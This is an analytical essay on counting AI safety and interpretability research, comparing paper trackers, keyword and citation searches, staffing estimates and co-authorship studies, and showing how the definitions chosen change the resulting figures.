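A tracker published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, meaning work on frontier models and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

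The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. It then divided these among 17 topics. The largest was interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by training models to be aligned, with 457.

| Year | Safety papers out of all accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
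| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |

An academic paper on Shapley values would probably go in the class with truthfulness and reliability, while one that finds a circuit for deception would go in the safety class. Many papers fall between these. A linguistics paper that trains probes on singular and plural subjects could go in either class, or under general capabilities, depending on how its abstract describes the work. The compilers call the boundary inherently fuzzy and publish the model's reasoning for every paper.

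The safety class is small, so modest errors in deciding which papers belong to it would change its size noticeably. If the model wrongly excluded 1% of the other 53,466 papers, the safety class should have had 535 more, an increase of 23%.

The tracker's summary does not give the number of explainable AI papers. The size of the combined class would not show it either, because that class would also include papers on why chatbots invent facts.

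### Counts by keyword, citation and institution

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field that runs to June 2026, counts papers by searching the preprint server arXiv. Its interpretability search originally included the word "interpretability" by itself, which matched almost all of general machine learning. The revised search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. It found about 34 papers in 2020, 69 in 2021, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025.

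This search leaves out most explainable AI but lets in NLP research through the word "probing". It therefore resembles the combined mechanistic and NLP pool from the opening example. It also shows how much depends on one search term, since the field's own name was too broad to use. (The tracker's figure of 657 covers eight years of conferences, so the match with the 2025 search result is a coincidence.)

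Searching topic by topic can count a paper twice. For example, a paper that uses a sparse autoencoder to find jailbreaks could appear under both interpretability and red-teaming. To avoid this, *A Genealogy* also uses one combined search that counts each safety paper once, which found 351 papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers also grew roughly tenfold over those four years, so by this measure mechanistic work kept pace with AI safety as a whole.

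Another approach is to follow citations. In 2026, a former trader who was new to the field used Claude to build a database of safety papers published since 2020. The first 350 or so papers came from Claude's own search and existing lists. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of these, and Claude kept roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety papers. The database has since grown to almost 4,000.

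This method reproduces the social boundaries of the field, because people tend to cite the community they know. A circuits paper that cites three well-known alignment papers becomes a candidate. The hospital study, which might cite LIME, SHAP and a dozen medical papers, would not reach Claude unless it also cited three of the original 350. The compiler acknowledges that the database is biased toward the papers it started from, and also suspects that most of the 4,000 papers are not substantive and were written mainly to advance academic careers, though the database doesn't measure this.

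Toner and Acharya also used citations, but they started with a map of the whole scientific literature and looked for clusters in it. That let them find a large body of work on extracting rules from networks, which a search that followed citations from alignment papers might have missed.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, selected papers by institution. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, of which 795 were academic and 383 corporate. Their definition is broad, covering the entire life of a product, including its effects on users. But they found most of their papers with terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", which a study of heat maps for an older kind of image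 classifier would usually not contain.

Strauss and colleagues also show that the choice between counting papers and counting citations can matter as much as the choice of which papers to include. They divided each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Universities produced 70% of the generative AI papers (3,578 of 5,105) but received only 40% of the citations (78,858 of 198,703), so companies lead when papers are weighted by citations. OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data.

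### Papers with ties to the safety ecosystem

Of these datasets, only the conference tracker reports how many safety papers have a link to safety organisations. Its compilers searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers, or 26%, had a confirmed link.

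The ranking of organisations depends on how the tracker's compilers assign credit. When they credit each paper only to the organisation that seems to have led it, the top three are MATS (a fellowship programme for new safety researchers) with 48 papers, the Montreal research institute Mila with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. When they count every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The compilers explain that company researchers often co-author or supervise work led by others. They also say their rule was lax toward organisations that aren't companies, so Mila got credit for some papers its members had only co-authored or mentored.

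Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the charitable funder that appears in the acknowledgements of the most papers, with 120. The Long-Term Future Fund is second, with 10.

The 26% figure could understate or overstate the safety ecosystem's share of papers. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, partly because some credits appear deep in appendices. If the same proportion of linked papers is missing, the true number is about 667, or 29%. But the list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mila, which employ many people who don't work on safety. A paper counts as linked even if its only tie is a researcher at one of these organizations who studies adversarial robustness for commercial reasons.

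A tie is also different from a motive. A doctoral student might take a grant from Open Philanthropy because it pays for two years of work on an interesting puzzle. A professor who fears an AI catastrophe might have only ordinary university funding, and so no tie. And the 26% covers all 17 safety topics, from interpretability to biological risks.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a tie to an organisation on the list, though a single paper could change that share by 11 points. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%). The share appears to have fallen more steeply than the slight decline the compilers describe. Subtracting those two years from their totals leaves about 445 linked papers out of roughly 1,340 for 2020 to 2025, or one in three. The 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS, but most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the listed organisations.

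### Adding explainable AI to the total

The tracker's 26% leaves out most explainable AI. If N explainability papers join the total and a fraction t of them have ties to safety organisations, the share becomes

share = (600 + tN) / (2,300 + N)

Nobody has published N for these conferences, so the values below are assumptions. The highest is 5,000, which would be about 9% of all accepted papers.

| Explainability papers added (N) | Share if none have ties | Share if 10% have ties |
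|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 500 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 21% |
| 2,300 | 13% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 15% |

As the number of added explainability papers (N) grows, the overall share with ties moves toward the share among those papers (t). If explainability researchers had ties as often as everyone else in the tracker, adding their papers would not change the overall share. If they had none, adding 2,300 papers would halve it, and adding 3,700 would lower it to 10%.

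Working out who does interpretability requires the same calculation for the 657 interpretability papers alone, but the tracker's summary does not report how many of those have ties. Since 600 papers have ties overall, the share among interpretability papers could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 91%.

Suppose people with links to safety organisations wrote half of the roughly 660 interpretability papers under the tracker's definition, or about 330. Adding 660 explainable AI papers by people without such links would lower their share from 50% to 25%, and adding 1,000 would lower it to about 20%. A definition that includes explainable AI could easily add that many.

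### Work that the counts miss

Counting only conference papers biases the total in the opposite direction. The tracker covers papers accepted to the main programmes of three conferences, and its compilers say that much safety research appears elsewhere, as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The tracker probably misses a lot of mechanistic interpretability work, since the community published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023 and Anthropic still publishes much of its work on its own site.

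Scholarly databases can have the same gap. Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, an open research database, but found that it contained none from Anthropic. They had to collect papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites instead. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have omitted Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders for Claude and attribution graphs.

ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic either, even though both are so prominent in the field. It includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, with 93 articles, perhaps partly because ETO's broad definition counts research on reliable self-driving systems.

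The citation-based database had a similar problem. When its compiler announced it, readers noticed that it contained nothing from Distill, so it lacked the Circuits thread. Most papers from Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* had preprint versions and were included, but two were missing. A former member of that team pointed out that the web versions contain many extra results and the team's monthly updates are also valuable. The compiler has since started work on adding forum posts.

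If most of the missing work comes from safety organisations, including it raises their share. Adding M items that all have ties gives (600 + M) / (2,300 + M), which reaches 50% when M is 1,100. The two corrections pull against each other:

| | No missing work added | 500 missing items added | 1,100 missing items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explainability papers added** | 26% | 39% | 50% |
| **1,000 added** | 18% | 29% | 39% |
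| **5,000 added** | 8% | 14% | 20% |

These figures are based on two extreme assumptions, that every missing item has a tie and that none of the explainability papers do. But someone could defend almost any number in the table by choosing what to include.

Deciding what counts as one item is also hard. A conference paper may represent a year's work by six people, while a forum post may describe a weekend's experiment. Suppose one group publishes its results as a single paper and another publishes the same amount of work as ten posts. Counting each post as a paper would credit the second group with ten times as much research, while ignoring posts would credit it with none.

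*You should go to ML conferences* offers a personal guess that ML conferences contain two to three times as much work relevant to the safety of current kinds of AI as someone would find by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. The guess doesn't separate interpretability from other topics.

### Why the totals cannot be divided by one another

Most of the tracker's 657 interpretability papers are not among the 4,200 in Toner and Acharya's clusters, so dividing 657 by 4,200, which gives about 16%, does not measure the share of interpretability research that is safety research. Toner and Acharya's papers date from before August 2021, and the tracker has only 66 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2021, so at least 591 of its interpretability papers cannot be among the 4,200.

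Dividing the 600 papers with ties by ETO's 45,000 safety articles would give 1.3%, a figure just as meaningless because it treats every article outside the three conferences as having no tie. ETO's corpus includes journals and conferences in every branch of AI, and its compilers never checked those articles for ties to safety organisations.

Even percentages calculated correctly within each dataset are hard to compare:

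| Dataset | Is explainable AI included? | Safety papers as a share of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Yes | 1.9 million papers in AI clusters | 0.8% |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Yes | All English-language AI research in its corpus | About 2% |
| Conference tracker | Mostly not | Papers accepted at three conferences | 4.2% |

The tracker defines safety more narrowly than ETO but reports a share twice as large. One reason is that its papers come from conferences on machine-learning methods, whereas ETO compares safety research with everything published about AI. Medicine alone accounts for nearly 200,000 articles in ETO's latest edition, or roughly 10% of English-language AI research. The tracker's period also covers more of the years in which safety research grew fastest.

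A sound estimate would require classifying each paper in a single collection by both its tradition and its authors' ties. The tracker's data and code are public, so someone could separate the papers on explainable AI from those on truthfulness and reliability, then search those papers for safety organisations. That would replace the assumed values of N and t with measured ones for the three conferences, but it would leave out blog posts and laboratory reports.

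## How the number of people changes with the definition

Counting people avoids having to decide how many blog posts equal one conference paper. Some researchers work on interpretability only part-time, so staffing estimates use full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work split among several people.

### A list of safety organisations

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 FTEs in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. He put non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, at another 500. For the technical estimate, he listed 70 organisations known for AI safety and made what he calls an intuitive guess of each one's FTEs after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. His guesses add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations he lists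 as having closed in 2024.

He gave each organisation one category. The ten in interpretability have 122 FTEs together, about 20% of the total. Anthropic has 40, the startup Goodfire 29, the nonprofit Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. The other six have 26 between them.

Allowing only one category per organisation overcounts interpretability researchers at some organisations and undercounts them at others. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams there, only one of which is called Interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs, OpenAI's 15 and EleutherAI's 5 are all in other categories, although all three have interpretability researchers. If only half of Anthropic's FTEs worked on interpretability, the total would fall to 102. Counting all of Anthropic's FTEs and everyone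 at the other three would raise the total to 172.

The apparent doubling since 2022 is also uncertain, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. If each organisation has had its present size since it was founded, as McAleese assumes, his list gives 386 FTEs for 2022 and growth of 56% instead of 100%. But this assumption overstates past numbers, since it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The true growth rate was probably between 56% and 100%.

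The totals may also be too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for earlier years, and suggested that he was still missing people and the true number was 50% to 100% higher. If that applied equally to interpretability, the 122 FTEs would become 183 to 244. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from adding organisations and partly from the new assumption about their size. He accepts that he may be missing many people at the large companies who work on safety only some of the time. Two hundred people spending one day a week on safety would add 40 FTEs, the same number he estimates for Anthropic.

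The starting list affects the interpretability count more than any of these corrections. It includes more than a dozen university groups, but only two of them, Bau's and Max Tegmark's, are in the interpretability category, with 17 FTEs between them. A university laboratory that works full-time on heat maps is not counted unless it is also known for AI safety.

A small number of such laboratories would change the result. Ten more university groups the size of Bau's would add 120 FTEs, and the organisations already in the category would then make up only about half of the combined total. If the missing explainability and NLP groups had 500 FTEs, their share would be 20%.

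### Estimates by research agenda

Arb Research estimated staffing by research agenda, meaning a body of work with similar methods or aims, whoever employs the researchers. Its section on interpretability has 14 agendas with an estimate:

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out circuits and test them by intervening | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Find features, mostly with sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
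| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts such as deception and watch for them | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Change activations to steer a model's behaviour | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to specific safety problems | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | Explore approaches that fit nowhere else | 30–60 |
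| Seven smaller agendas | Build lie detectors and study how training changes a model, among other things | 74–254 |

The ranges add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, but this sum includes some people several times. Neel Nanda appears under five of the agendas. The agendas "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same range, so the sum may include one group of people twice.

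The sum would be correct if nobody worked on more than one agenda. If everyone on the smaller agendas also belonged to the reverse-engineering group, the total would be 100 to 200. If each person worked on two agendas on average, it would be 192 to 467. McAleese's figure of 122 is near the low end of these estimates.

Arb Research defines AI safety by its purpose, as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. In practice, it found papers mainly by their wording and who wrote them. It searched a preprint server for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and collected every paper by about 120 safety researchers. It also read posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong and followed several other lists of links. A paper on Shapley values for loan decisions would probably use none of the search terms, even if its author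 wanted to make AI safer.

The compilers say they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They also warn that leaving someone out is not strong evidence that the person's work is irrelevant. A reader complained that a section on a different subject in an early version listed papers with made-up titles. That section now lists real ones.

Both estimates describe 2025 and report growth of roughly 20% a year. At that rate, McAleese's 604 FTEs would have grown to about 725 by 2026, and his 122 in interpretability to about 146.

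### Ten groups under different rules

The ten groups below show how the rules apply to particular researchers. Six are on McAleese's list, and the other four are led by academics or come from academic traditions. Yonatan Belinkov and Mor Geva are NLP researchers who study the internals of language models. Wojciech Samek helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to expose the horse classifier. Been Kim worked on the randomisation tests for heat maps and is now at Google DeepMind.

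| Group | Background | On McAleese's list (FTEs) | In his interpretability category | In Arb Research's interpretability agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | Yes (40) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | Yes (30) | No | Yes |
| Goodfire | Startup | Yes (29) | Yes | As a funder |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Yes (15) | Yes | Through its co-founder Jacob Steinhardt |
| David Bau's group | University | Yes (12) | Yes | Yes |
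| EleutherAI | Nonprofit | Yes (5) | No | Through papers by its staff |
| Yonatan Belinkov's group | University, NLP | No | No | Yes |
| Mor Geva's group | University, NLP | No | No | Through her papers |
| Been Kim | Explainable AI | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Wojciech Samek's group | Explainable AI | No | No | Not named |
| **Groups counted** | | **6** | **4** | **9** |

All ten would count if the definition included any research on why models behave as they do. Limiting the count to organisations known for AI safety removes Belinkov, Geva and Samek. Also requiring the organisations to be in the interpretability category removes Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. This second requirement is hard to defend, because Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders against linear probes and started the debate about pragmatic interpretability.

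Samek is the only one missing from all three columns, but one of the reverse-engineering papers that Arb Research lists introduces relevance patching, which adapts his method to circuits. A count based on the people named would leave him out even though his method is in use, much like the linguist whose probes later detected deception.

Neither dataset records motives, but public statements suggest them for two of the groups. Amodei has argued for interpretability at Anthropic as a way to catch dangerous models, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind says its priority is making AGI go well. Kim is harder to classify. In 2017 she and Doshi-Velez defended interpretability with examples such as medical treatment and self-driving cars. Arb Research lists a 2025 paper led by Kim that presents interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose control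 of society to AI systems. Someone who judged motive from individual papers might count her for the 2025 paper but not the 2017 one.

People in the same group can also have different motives, so it is risky to assign one motive to the whole group. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the 12 FTEs in Bau's group come from people who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe. Counting by person would include those 5 FTEs, but counting by group would include all 12 or none.

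### People, money and students who cross over

Some researchers move between the groups within a single year. Arb Research lists a 2025 paper on adapting models to sparse autoencoders that Joshua Engels wrote with Tegmark, whose university group is listed separately on McAleese's list. Engels was also the second author of the Google DeepMind team's essay on pragmatic interpretability, published the same year. He could be counted in either group that year, depending on when the count was made.

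Michael Hanna is a similar case. He led the 2024 study, written with Belinkov and another academic, that brought integrated gradients into circuit discovery. In 2025 he led the release of open-source circuit-tracing tools, which Arb Research includes among Anthropic's outputs. He would count as an NLP academic based on his 2024 co-authors, or as part of Anthropic's safety work based on the 2025 project.

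One person can also belong to two organisations. McAleese gives Steinhardt's research group 9 FTEs and separately lists Transluce, where Steinhardt also works, with 15. An FTE estimate can divide his time between the two, but a headcount would include him twice unless someone compared the lists of names.

Safety funders and general science funders also support some of the same kinds of research. Arb Research names Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and the US National Science Foundation among the funders of research on extracting knowledge that a model contains but does not output. If any grant from Open Philanthropy or Anthropic made someone a safety researcher, two students doing the same experiments could be counted differently because they had different funders.

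Companies also support academic work. Arb Research lists Google DeepMind and Goodfire as funders of research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular step-by-step procedure. It names Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard, both at Stanford, among the researchers. Neither is on McAleese's list, though it does include the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 FTEs.

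Training programmes make the boundaries even less clear. McAleese counts 20 FTEs at the MATS fellowship, 30 at Apart Research, and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes. He classes all three entries as miscellaneous research, so none of these 60 FTEs count towards interpretability, although it has been popular among people training in AI safety.

Short fellowships also widen the gap between the number of people and the number of FTEs. Suppose that 100 PhD students each spend three months a year at a fellowship like MATS and the rest at a university. The fellowship trains 100 people but provides 25 FTEs of research. If 40 of them come from explainability labs and work on circuits during the fellowship, they add 10 FTEs to safety-related interpretability. A count by membership could include all 40 as safety researchers, even if they all went back to working on heat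 maps afterwards.

### Counting authors at academic conferences

Lists of authors produce much larger numbers. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They looked for 114 keywords associated with AI safety and 102 associated with AI ethics, then had a language model discard papers whose main subject was neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They gave each paper a score:

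score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as safety, a paper with a score of 0 counted as ethics, and a paper with any score in between counted as mixed. Authors were classified the same way, based on all their papers together.

| Authors | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
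| With at least two of the papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The safety column includes 9,634 people, 16 times McAleese's 604 FTEs, but the two figures measure different things. An author may have helped with only one paper in six years. Requiring a second paper removes 87% of the safety authors, including people who had only just started.

The proportion of mixed authors rises from 18% to 51% when people with only one paper are excluded. Part of the rise occurs because each additional paper is another chance to use a word from the other list. If each paper by a safety researcher has a 20% chance of containing an ethics keyword, someone with one paper has an 80% chance of remaining in the safety column, compared with 33% for someone with five.

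These totals can't be used to count mechanistic interpretability researchers, because Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include both "explainability" and "mechanistic interpretability". A researcher who works on heat maps and one who works on circuits can both count as safety authors. The ethics keywords include "transparency" and "AI in healthcare". If the abstract of the hospital team's study contained "explainability" and "AI in healthcare", the study would score 1/2 and the whole team would be classed as mixed. But the study might be removed before scoring, because Roytburg and Miller told the language model to exclude papers that merely apply AI to another field.

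The same step probably removed many NLP academics. The language model kept 2,156 (35%) of the 6,174 NLP papers that contained a keyword. The linguist's study of singular and plural subjects would be an obvious paper to discard, since its main topic is neither safety nor ethics.

Workshop attendance is a cruder measure because it mainly reflects interest in the subject, not how much research people do. More than 600 people attended the NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability, about five times the number of FTEs in McAleese's interpretability category, but they probably included students and curious people from other fields. Author lists from BlackboxNLP and the World Conference on Explainable AI would come closer to a count of active academics if someone removed duplicates and estimated how much time each author spends on the work.

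### Who writes papers together

Co-authorship could show whether the two traditions are separate communities. Roytburg and Miller mapped collaborations among the 4,564 people with at least two papers and reported that 83.1% of these collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

The overall figure of 83% is higher than both the safety figure and the ethics figure, which seems odd. The three are consistent if there were about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the two fields. The safety figure is then 2.8 out of 3.8, the ethics figure 2.1 out of 3.1, and the overall figure 4.9 out of 5.9. But this works only if collaborations with mixed authors don't count, so the 83% seems to leave out half the people in the network, including those most likely to connect the two fields.

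Other results from the study suggest a smaller divide. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five collaborations connected 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9% of pairs with one of each. Ethics authors were thus slightly better connected to safety authors than to one another. The figure for cross-field pairs was still below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

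The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. The figure was still 53% with random labels, so most of this concentration has little to do with the division between the two fields.

The study also divides researchers along a different line from the one between explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability. If Samek and Olah wrote a paper together, and both had published only under safety keywords, it would count as a collaboration within safety. Someone would have to relabel the authors by tradition to learn how often people from the two traditions work together.

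Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare methods more directly, though they count papers, not people. In their 3,555 papers, sparse autoencoders for language models and circuit analysis appeared almost only in the safety papers. This is partly because they took the ethics papers from two conferences, while some of the laboratories and researchers on their safety list specialise in circuits. Most explainable AI research appears in neither source.

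The researchers classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they did little to address or combine the two fields' concerns. But a paper on attention heads can fall into this group simply because it has no reason to discuss ethics. A language model scored the papers, and its scores initially agreed only modestly with the researchers' own. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement is less independent.

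The separation between ethics and safety research was much weaker for older methods. Researchers in both fields used saliency maps, counterfactual explanations and gradients to explain decisions. Both also used autoencoders, in ethics to study bias in a model's representations and in safety to look for concepts that people can understand.
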